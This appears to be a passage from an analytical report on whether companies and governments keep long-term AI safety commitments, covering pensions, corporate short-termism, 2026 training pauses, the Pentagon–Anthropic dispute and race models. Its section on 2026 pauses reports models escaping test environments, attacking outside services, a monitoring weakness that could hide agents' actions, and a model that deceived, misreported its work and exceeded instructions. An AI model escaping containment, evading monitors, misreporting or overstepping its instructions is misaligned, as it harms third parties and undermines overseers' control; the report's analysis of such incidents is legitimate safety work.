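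Canada's 1997 pension reform is a good example of governments acting early. Actuaries had warned that contributions to the Canada Pension Plan would eventually have to exceed 14% of covered wages to keep it going. The federal government and most provinces agreed to raise contributions from under 6% to 9.9% by 2003, and to have a separate board invest the surplus. The fund held more than C$700 billion by 2025. The reform was politically easier because the governing Liberals faced an opposition split among four parties and the provinces shared the blame. The American government acted much later in its own crisis, and when Congress rescued Social Security in 1983, the main fund was only months from being unable to pay full benefits on time.

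Ten decisions in four rich countries can't show how often governments meet these conditions. Pensions are also unusually easy to plan for over the long term. Everyone who will retire in 40 years is already alive, so actuaries can count them, and the workers who pay more can expect a pension in return. AI has neither advantage, because forecasts of AGI differ by decades and a developer that loses billions by delaying a model gets only a small part of the benefit.

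Jacobs's condition about political safety gives some support to the case for insulation. But his condition about belief may be harder to meet for AI, because a secure government that doubts the danger has no reason to act.

### Are elections to blame?

On average, countries without real elections don't seem to plan further ahead than democracies, which is evidence against the idea that elections cause short-sightedness. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2019) studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and estimated that becoming a democracy raised income per person by about 20% over 25 years. Investment and schooling rose too. Countries often become democratic after a recession, so a rebound might exaggerate the gain, but the researchers tried to allow for this in several ways and got similar results.

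Autocrats can lose power too, often more violently than democratic leaders. Mancur Olson argued that a ruler who expects to stay will protect property so that he can tax it for years, while one who fears a coup will seize what he can. In 1996, he, Christopher Clague, Philip Keefer and Stephen Knack found that property was safer under autocrats who had held power longer, and safest in long-lasting democracies.

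Political spending cycles can arise without competitive elections, as they have in China. Gang Guo (2009) examined county budgets there from 1997 to 2002. Spending grew fastest in local leaders' third and fourth years in office, about when they would want to impress the superiors who decide on promotions. The data cover only six years, but the result suggests that officials can neglect the future to please their superiors as well as voters.

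Climate change is a closer match for AI, because many of the benefits of cutting emissions arrive late and go to people in other countries. Michèle Bättig and Thomas Bernauer (2009) compared 185 countries from 1990 to 2004. They found that democracies made stronger commitments to deal with climate change, but it was unclear whether they did better on emissions. This is a reason to doubt that an AI accord would by itself change what governments do.

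We can't infer from these averages whether the Chinese government will handle AI more patiently than the American one. An autocrat can impose a long-term plan quickly, but is very hard to remove if impatient or mistaken.

### Managers and earnings targets

Company managers also answer to people who can replace them, and share prices move every day. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives in the United States and interviewed 20 more. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value. To make earnings smoother, 78% would give up some value, although most of them said only a small amount.

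Only about a tenth of the executives the researchers approached took part, and people don't always do what they say in surveys. But the respondents were admitting something unflattering, so they probably didn't exaggerate.

The result is worrying for AI safety because a manager could cut long-term safety research or shorten a test without investors noticing for some time. It is weaker evidence of how much damage such decisions do, since an executive who trims the maintenance budget by 2% to meet a target is short-sighted but not necessarily reckless.

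### Listed and private companies

If the stock market makes companies short-sighted, private companies should invest differently from listed ones. In *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist compared listed American companies with similar private ones and found that the listed companies invested substantially less and reacted less when investment opportunities changed. The difference was largest in industries where share prices are most sensitive to earnings news, as one would expect if managers were protecting the share price. According to Asker and Ljungqvist's *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*, the data on private companies from 2001 to 2011 covered around 300,000 firm-years (a firm-year is one company observed for one year).

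The researchers had to assume that closely held private companies face less short-term pressure. That is plausible, but companies choose whether to list, and those that do may differ from private ones in ways that matching by size and industry doesn't account for. Naomi Feldman and colleagues (2021) found in American tax returns that listed companies invested more in research and development than comparable private ones. Listing may therefore discourage some kinds of investment and encourage others.

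Listing on a stock market could help innovation by bringing in capital, or harm it through market pressure and departing staff, as Shai Bernstein explains in *IPOs and Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012). Companies choose whether to list, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of listing. To address this, *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compares companies that listed with companies that applied to list but withdrew. A fall in the NASDAQ index shortly after an application makes withdrawal more likely but has little to do with how inventive the company is, so Bernstein could treat market swings as a nearly random influence on which companies listed.

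Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) estimates that the quality of listed companies' own inventions, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40% over five years. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. But the companies also hired new people and bought innovations from outside, so the results don't show that they innovated less overall. Patents capture only part of what a company discovers, and the inventors may have left because they could now sell their shares, a reason unrelated to how far ahead managers plan.

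Now that Anthropic is listed, many of its staff could leave in the same way, and a safety team that loses its best people is hard to rebuild. A company can buy a start-up to replace a lost product idea, but there are few alignment teams to buy.

The findings on investment are harder to apply to frontier AI developers because economists usually see underinvestment as the harm caused by short-termism, whereas many critics of these developers think they invest too much in making models more capable. Those critics might be pleased if a stock market listing made a developer spend less on training, but it would be bad if the developer cut its safety budget and not its training budget.

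### Missing cancer research

Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams (2015) looked for research that companies had never done. Drug companies have to prove that a cancer drug works, often by showing that patients live longer. This takes a few years if most patients die soon, and perhaps 15 if most survive much longer. The researchers compared cancers by type and stage and found far fewer private trials for patients who were likely to live longer.

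Patents are one likely reason. A patent lasts 20 years, and companies usually apply for it before trials begin, so a long trial uses up most of the patent's life. Suppose a drug would earn $1 billion a year until its patent expires.

| | Three-year trial | 15-year trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years of protected sales | 17 | 5 |
| Value to a perfectly patient company | $17 billion | $5 billion |
| Value at a 10% discount rate | $6.0 billion | $0.9 billion |

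Even a company that doesn't discount future profits prefers the short trial by more than three to one. Discounting raises the ratio to nearly seven to one. Budish and his colleagues couldn't fully separate the two causes, and it is hard to know which of the missing trials would have succeeded. They still estimate a large loss, about 890,000 years of life among Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003.

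The shortage of long-term research didn't appear in blood cancers, for which regulators have often accepted early signs of success, such as blood counts, instead of waiting to see who survives. The shortage was also milder in publicly funded trials.

Some AI safety research has a similar problem. A company can't easily sell a proof that models will still obey people in ten years, and rivals could copy the method once the company published it. A trusted early measure of alignment would give developers something to aim for, and public funding could pay for work that no developer would profit from. But an early measure is useful only if it predicts the later outcome, as a blood count predicts survival. A safety test that doesn't predict how a model behaves later could make the situation worse by rewarding developers for passing it.

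### The sceptics

Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, and Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at Chicago, doubt that stock markets make companies seriously short-sighted. Kaplan points out that critics have made this complaint for decades. If they had been right in the 1980s, he argues, American companies would have run out of profitable projects by now, but profits have stayed high. Private investors would also have earned exceptional returns by funding the projects that listed companies turned down, and he doesn't see such returns.

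Roe adds that investors have valued some companies very highly even though their profits were far off. Amazon went public in 1997 and didn't make a full-year profit until 2003. Research spending has also risen during the period when markets were said to be discouraging it.

AI fits well with the view that markets look beyond the next quarter. Anthropic's listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion, more than 18 times its annualised revenue. For investors to earn 10% a year without dividends, the company would have to be worth about $3.9 trillion after a decade. Its spending commitments run as late as 2036.

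But high prices can reflect excitement, or a hope of selling to someone more excited, rather than patience, as they did during the dot-com bubble. Markets can also be patient with a few celebrated companies while being impatient with ordinary ones. In a 2011 study of 624 British and American companies, Andrew Haldane and Richard Davies of the Bank of England estimated that investors discounted future cash flows by 5–10% a year too much. At those rates, a profit ten years away would lose an extra 40% to 65% of its value. Their estimate depends on how much discounting the risks justified, which sceptics can reasonably dispute.

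Even if Roe and Kaplan are right, their argument concerns profit, and a company that is patient about profit can still harm others. A more patient oil company, for example, might drill for longer. Roe himself argues in *Missing the Target* (2022) that people blame short horizons for damage such as climate change when the real problem is that companies don't pay for harming others.

Investors' patience could even make frontier AI development more dangerous. Impatient investors would have refused to fund years of losses in pursuit of AGI, a technology that might transform the economy.

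### Putting both on one scale

Discount rates allow a rough comparison. In a survey by James Poterba and Lawrence Summers, published in 1995, chief executives of large American companies required an average return of 12.2% a year after inflation to approve a project. The British Treasury tells officials to use a discount rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years of most public projects.

Governments can be more short-sighted in their spending than in their official rules. Healy and Malhotra's estimate implies that a dollar spent on disaster preparedness saved at least $7.37. That is a return of about 28% a year even if the savings took eight years to arrive, yet the government spent little on preparedness.

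| Who is deciding | Yearly discount rate | What a harm of 100 in 30 years counts as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British officials who follow the Treasury's rule | 3.5% | 36 |
| Chief executives in the 1995 survey | 12.2% | 3 |
| American government, judging by disaster spending | 28% | 0.06 |

The 28% figure is very uncertain. The low end of its error range is about 6%, and the estimate assumes that the next project to be funded would be like the average one. It may also result more from preparedness being invisible than from any dislike of waiting. Executives' required returns are an imperfect measure too, because they include an allowance for risk and for managers overselling projects.

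Governments appear more patient than companies by their official rules, though they may be less patient in practice. But the two figures cover different harms. The Treasury's rule covers costs and benefits to British society, while an executive normally counts what his company gains or loses. If the company would bear only 1% of the harm, the executive's figure of 3 falls to 0.03, which is lower than the worst figure for government. Anyone who wants companies to guide AI because governments are impatient needs to explain what would make companies take the other 99% into account.

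No published study seems to measure time horizons inside frontier developers or the agencies that oversee them. Researchers could do one fairly cheaply. They could ask how soon a safety project must produce results to get computing power, and compare that with the deadline for a product. They could also check whether developers meet their dated safety goals as often as their dated product goals. Anthropic already publishes dated safety goals, but outsiders would need its internal product schedule to make the comparison.

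## Whether long-term commitments hold when they become costly

AI companies and governments have made many promises about safety when those promises were easy to keep. Some later became hard to keep because doing so meant giving up money, votes or a lead over rivals. How the companies and governments responded tests their patience more directly than a survey or investment figures do.

### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

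In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's commercial business. OpenAI promised that the directors would put its mission ahead of profit, and warned investors to think of their money almost as a donation. The promise became hard to keep on 17 November, when four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with them.

They gave the public no examples at the time. Helen Toner, one of the four, said the following year that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Bret Taylor, who became chairman after the crisis, replied that an independent review had found no safety reason for the dismissal.

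The board's decision to dismiss Altman nearly destroyed OpenAI. It put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares to investors, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

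Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The law firm WilmerHale finished its review of the removal in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. He then rejoined the board.

OpenAI's old board had the legal right to dismiss a chief executive, and no court or regulator overruled it. But neither the board nor the attorneys general who supervise charities could make anyone work for his replacement. This suggests that a board's legal powers are of little use if most of the staff would leave when it used them. The dispute is poor evidence of whether OpenAI would stop a dangerous project, because it was about trust rather than a particular model.

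### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safety measures in place in time. The pledge had an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. From October 2024, the policy also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

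Keeping the pledge became much more expensive as Anthropic grew. Its revenue in 2023 was about $100 million, or $50 million over six months. By February 2026 its annualised revenue was about $14 billion, or $7 billion over six months. Anthropic would have kept some sales during a pause in training, but it could have lost customers to a rival with better models.

Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026. Besides its argument about careless rivals, it gave reasons drawn from experience. It had hoped that clear danger thresholds would help persuade others to act, but tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. Governments had moved slowly and had become more interested in competitiveness. Some of the security that the policy required for the most capable models was probably impossible for any company to achieve without government help. Jared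 Kaplan, one of the founders, told TIME that Anthropic wouldn't have helped anyone by stopping training models.

Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and no outsider had the authority to stop it. As far as is publicly known, Anthropic never had to pause under the old rule, so nobody can tell whether it would have. Within six months it was pausing some of its work anyway.

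### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. They also hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity.

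OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Many Astra workloads had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, while smaller training runs and tests continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI stressed these measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

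OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring system needed about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. But the company slowed much less than the Astra project, because it increased training of other models at the same time. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later.

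Another escape soon followed, on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed those flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It now trains frontier models without live internet access.

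Outsiders have little way of checking whether OpenAI resumed frontier training at the right time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in a separate review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

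OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its instructions without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI announced the decision on 28 September and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 days later (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*).

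OpenAI itself decided that GPT-6.2 was good enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that a model needs a safety review before each new stage. The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine the review's conclusions, and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendations.

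Anthropic disclosed a similar problem in the summer, after its models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 30 November Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive announced the pause in an essay. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. Pausing general release doesn't by itself prevent Anthropic from training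 more capable models or using them internally.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped after the news. Investors may have thought that a delay would cost less than an accident, or taken it as a sign that the next model was very capable. A single day's rise is weak evidence either way, especially for shares that had already lost about a fifth of their opening price by the morning after their first day of trading.

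Amodei presents such choices as proof that Anthropic acts on its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that circumstances sometimes force the company's decisions in ways that are hard to see from outside. The pauses are therefore difficult to interpret, because a company that has just discovered its models attacking strangers may have little choice but to stop for a while.

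### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits on military use

In the same week of February 2026 that it dropped its pause pledge, Anthropic refused to lift two limits on the American military's use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

Anthropic had a military contract worth up to $200 million, but refusing could cost it much more. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain, including the work of military contractors. The government normally reserves the label "supply chain risk" for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic told a court that the dispute could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

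Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, defended the decision on CNBC the day after Anthropic's listing. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said the company's terms ruled out weapons development and battle-management software, which contractors obviously need. Those restrictions are much broader than the two limits Anthropic describes, so the sides disagree even about what the company refused.

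In court, the government cited an agency where Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions. It also said Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would breach its terms. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), officials feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

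Anthropic says the government punished it for keeping limited safeguards and speaking about them publicly. It also denied being a supply chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the reported refusals, and that the government abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery.

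The two sides have each won once because Hegseth used two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the supply chain risk designation under one of them, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, but it could not tell contractors to avoid unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

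On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that the court did not require hostile intent, only that a supplier might limit something the government considered necessary for its operations. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malice.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the judges to take the case, because they have reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since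 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile the second designation remains in force, and the Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products.

The military reasonably complains that a commander can't depend on software that might refuse an order halfway through an operation. But the Pentagon could deal with this by choosing another supplier, which Judge Lin allowed it to do. The government's position is also awkward because American forces used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to CNBC reporting repeated by Freedom Bunker.

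This case complicates the argument for having governments enforce companies' safety promises, because the government used its legal power to punish a company for keeping its own limits. The appeals court's reasoning could apply to any American supplier whose restrictions get in the way of government operations, so other developers now have a reason to avoid such promises.

### Government commitments that changed

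Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers report large training runs and the results of safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months later. He needed only a signature to do so because Biden had issued the order without a new statute. Keeping it would have annoyed supporters who wanted less regulation and broken a promise in the Republican platform. The Commerce Department had proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but hadn't finished them.

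The US AI Safety Institute survived in a different form. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023, and in August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give it access to new models before release. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre kept testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and took on the task of assessing foreign AI. Congress had never established the institute by law, so a new administration could change its aims as easily as Hungary's government weakened its commissioner for future generations.

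In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have set binding safety requirements for developers of AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess the risk of catastrophe, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and critics warned that AI companies might leave the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote but didn't.

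When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he declined to make a commitment rather than breaking an existing one. Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

The European Union's commitment to regulate AI became costly after the AI Act had passed. The Act places duties such as risk management and human oversight on companies that offer "high-risk" systems, including software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. Most of these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, with another year for AI built into products such as medical devices. But European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies needed, and businesses complained about the cost of complying without them.

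The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Parliament and the member states agreed, and their amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It moved the deadline for most systems back 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in products back 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

### Correcting a rule or breaking a promise

A government that kept every AI rule it wrote in 2023 would now have some bad ones. An important question is therefore whether the facts behind a promise have changed or the promise has only become harder to keep.

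Anthropic dropped its pledge partly because its tests had proved harder to interpret than it expected. Its other reason was that rivals might not pause with it, but it already knew this in 2023, and the pledge was valuable mainly because it would bind the company in that situation. The EU had a practical reason for delay because the standards were missing, although it had set the ambitious timetable itself.

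Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office, before his own officials had reviewed how it was working. Voters had elected a president with different aims, and he had told them what he would do, so he didn't act in bad faith. But developers and foreign governments that had relied on Biden's order still couldn't rely on the United States. For a democracy to keep a long-term commitment, the commitment has to hold even after voters elect someone who never agreed to it.

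OpenAI's decision to abandon a launch date for GPT-6.1 is the easiest to defend, because it responded to tests that gave a new reason for caution. A useful check on any change is whether the organisation also tightens its rules when the evidence is bad, even if that is expensive. OpenAI did so in August when it extended its monitoring. Anthropic's policy has also become stricter in places.

### Why some promises held

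Making a commitment legally binding seems to make retreat slower and more visible without preventing it. Trump could revoke an order alone in one day, whereas the EU needed about eight months and the consent of its parliament and member states to postpone the duties, and it did not repeal them. If they had failed to agree in time, the duties would have begun on the original date. Legal force also makes politicians more reluctant to commit, as Newsom was.

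None of these pauses had an outside enforcer, so outside enforcement can't explain why the companies kept their promises. No outsider had a clear right to stop OpenAI from continuing training in August or Anthropic from releasing its next model in December. Nobody can enforce the White House Accord either.

SB 53 lets California punish a developer that ignores its own published framework. OpenAI (2026) published one in May to show how its practices match that law and the EU's code of practice. But a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A law like this would penalise a developer that secretly ignored a promise to pause, but it would not have stopped Anthropic from openly withdrawing its promise.

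Public incidents better explain the pauses. The summer pauses at both companies followed the discovery that their models had attacked real organisations, and the September pause followed another escape. The delays also cost the companies fairly little. OpenAI's training pauses lasted 11 days and two weeks, and GPT-6.2 arrived only weeks after the planned launch of GPT-6.1. Neither company has yet paused for six months, during which Anthropic would still owe about $56 billion for computing power.

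The Pentagon dispute fits this pattern less well. Anthropic kept its limits even though no one was enforcing them, no incident had prompted it to, and it faced heavy losses. But it also had something to gain. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store within days of the refusal, and many of Anthropic's employees had joined because of its principles.

Employees may be the closest thing these companies have to an enforcer of their commitments. In 2023 OpenAI's staff defeated the board by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's leaders would have risked losing staff by giving in to the Pentagon. Such pressure is powerful but unreliable, because it depends on what employees want. They might, for example, support a principle that loses the company a contract but oppose a pause that reduces the value of their shares.

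These dozen cases, chosen because they were famous, can't show whether companies or governments keep their promises more often. Companies announce pauses that make them look careful but may not announce that they shortened a safety test, whereas governments usually have to break their promises in public. If companies kept 50 of every 100 promises, and the public heard about all 50 but only 25 of the 50 they broke, companies would appear to keep two-thirds of their promises.

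OpenAI's two training pauses and its shelved release aren't independent cases, because they came within about two months at a company already under intense scrutiny. It is also impossible to tell how much the written promises mattered, because Anthropic paused releases after withdrawing its pledge, and OpenAI might have paused in August without its framework.

| Commitment | Cost of keeping it | Decision | Who could have enforced it | What happened next |
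| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board controls the company | Most of the staff and a share sale at an $86 billion valuation | Reversed Altman's dismissal within five days, November 2023 | The board, in law | Three of the four directors who had removed him left, and he later rejoined the board |
| Anthropic pauses if its safeguards aren't ready | Falling behind rivals | Dropped the pledge, February 2026 | Anthropic's board | It now promises to delay only in particular situations |
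| OpenAI protects "Critical" models during development | Delayed research and extra computing power | Paused some training for two weeks, August 2026 | OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI contains its models during training | 11 days of frontier training | Paused after an escape, September 2026 | OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee | Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access |
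| OpenAI releases only models that meet its safety standards | A planned October launch | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee | GPT-6.2 Astra released on 17 November |
| Anthropic keeps its tests and training safe | Several weeks of riskier training | Paused that training and outside cyber evaluations, summer 2026 | Anthropic | Wider pause on releases in November |
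| Anthropic releases advanced models only when safety keeps up | Delayed sales, though its shares rose | Paused general release, November 2026 | Anthropic | No end date announced with the pause |
| Anthropic limits military uses of Claude | Defence business | Kept the limits, February 2026 | Anthropic, through its contract terms | One designation struck down, the other in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |
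| US developers report large training runs and safety tests | Support from opponents of regulation | Trump revoked the order, January 2025 | The president | Reporting rules never finished |
| The US AI Safety Institute works on AI safety | Conflict with the new administration's aims | Renamed CAISI with new priorities, June 2025 | The Commerce Department | Voluntary testing continued |
| California makes developers guard against catastrophe (SB 1047) | Industry opposition and the risk that companies leave | Newsom vetoed the bill, September 2024 | The legislature, by overriding the veto | Milder law signed a year later |
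| The EU regulates high-risk AI from August 2026 | Compliance costs before standards were ready | Postponed the duties by 12 to 16 months, July 2026 | The European Parliament and member states, by refusing the delay | Duties now due in December 2027 and August 2028 |

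## Whether longer horizons help while developers compete

The training pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks, which gave rivals little time to catch up. A developer that stopped for a year might lose its lead for good. An executive who cares about the year 2050 could therefore keep racing, because a company that falls behind may have no influence on what happens then. A longer horizon leads some developers to slow down while others keep racing, depending on whether they will face the same rivals again and how bad they think a rival's victory would be.

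### When the same rivals meet again

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither acts selfishly than if both do. Suppose two developers, A and B, decide before each new generation of models whether to race or to leave enough time for safety work. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | B slows down | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
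| A slows down | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Economists call these payoffs T (5, for racing while the other slows down), R (3, for slowing down together), P (1, for racing together) and S (0, for slowing down alone). The dilemma arises whenever T > R > P > S. If the developers play only once, both race and each gets 1.

If they play repeatedly, each can threaten to race for ever once the other cheats. How well this threat works depends on the *discount factor*, δ, which is the weight a developer gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. A developer that always slows down gets R/(1 − δ) in total. One that cheats gets T now and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Slowing down is at least as good if

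δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

With one round a year, a developer that discounts at 10% has a δ of about 0.91. It gets 33 by slowing down and 15 by cheating, so it has a strong reason to cooperate. A very impatient developer with a δ of 0.4 gets 5 by slowing down and 5.7 by cheating. Longer horizons help here by making cooperation possible, but they don't guarantee it, because both developers will still race if each expects the other to.

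Cooperation also requires that the game is likely to continue and that developers notice cheating quickly. Suppose there is a 30% chance after each round that the game ends, and that a developer can cheat for two rounds before its rival notices. Even a perfectly patient developer then gets a slightly higher expected payoff by cheating (10.1 against 10). If both developers know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. The threat of retaliation then can't deter cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A developer that expects the next model to build all later ones may think it is already in the last round.

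### A race with one winner

Now suppose the developers race only once, for a decisive lead. One developer has to choose between racing and slowing down while its rival races. These numbers are illustrative too.

| | Racing | Slowing down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate profit | 2 | 0 |
| Chance of winning | 50% | 20% |
| Chance that the winner's AI is safe | 80% | 90% |
| Long-run value if a rival's safe win is worth 20 | 48 | 32.4 |
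| Long-run value if a rival's safe win is worth 80 | 72 | 75.6 |

A safe win is worth 100 to the developer and a catastrophe is worth 0. If a rival's safe win is worth 20, the long-run value of racing is 0.8 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20) = 48, compared with 0.9 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 20) = 32.4 for slowing down. Racing also brings the immediate profit, so the developer races no matter how patient it is.

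If a rival's safe win is worth 80 to a developer, slowing down has the higher long-run value, and a perfectly patient developer prefers it even after counting the profit of 2 from racing (75.6 against 74). A developer that halves all future value still races, because it values racing at 2 + 36 = 38 and slowing down at 37.8. Patience changes the decision here only because the developer doesn't mind losing very much. With these odds, even a perfectly patient developer prefers slowing down only if a rival's safe win is worth more than 75 to it.

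The example assumes that the rival doesn't react, that the developer chooses only once and knows the odds, and that no regulators, employees or customers influence the developer. It also treats a catastrophe as worth zero, not as a loss. If the developer counted a catastrophe as a loss of more than 176, it would slow down even when a rival's win was worth only 20. A company that had to bear all the harm it did to other people might count it as that large a loss.

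Sharing the prize could also change the decision. Suppose the two developers agree to split the winnings, so that each gets 60 whoever wins. Racing is then worth 2 + 0.8 × 60 = 50 and slowing down is worth 0.9 × 60 = 54. Bostrom's plan for worldwide share ownership relies partly on this effect. Sharing works for money, but executives and governments may also want the power that comes with winning, which is harder to split.

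### *Racing to the Precipice*

The best-known published model of such a race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), has no discount rate. In it, n teams each have a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A rival's win worth 20 out of 100 in the earlier example corresponds to an enmity of 0.8.

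If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or 1 if that is lower. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, each chooses 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. The formulas give these results for μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everybody knows every team's capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
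| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

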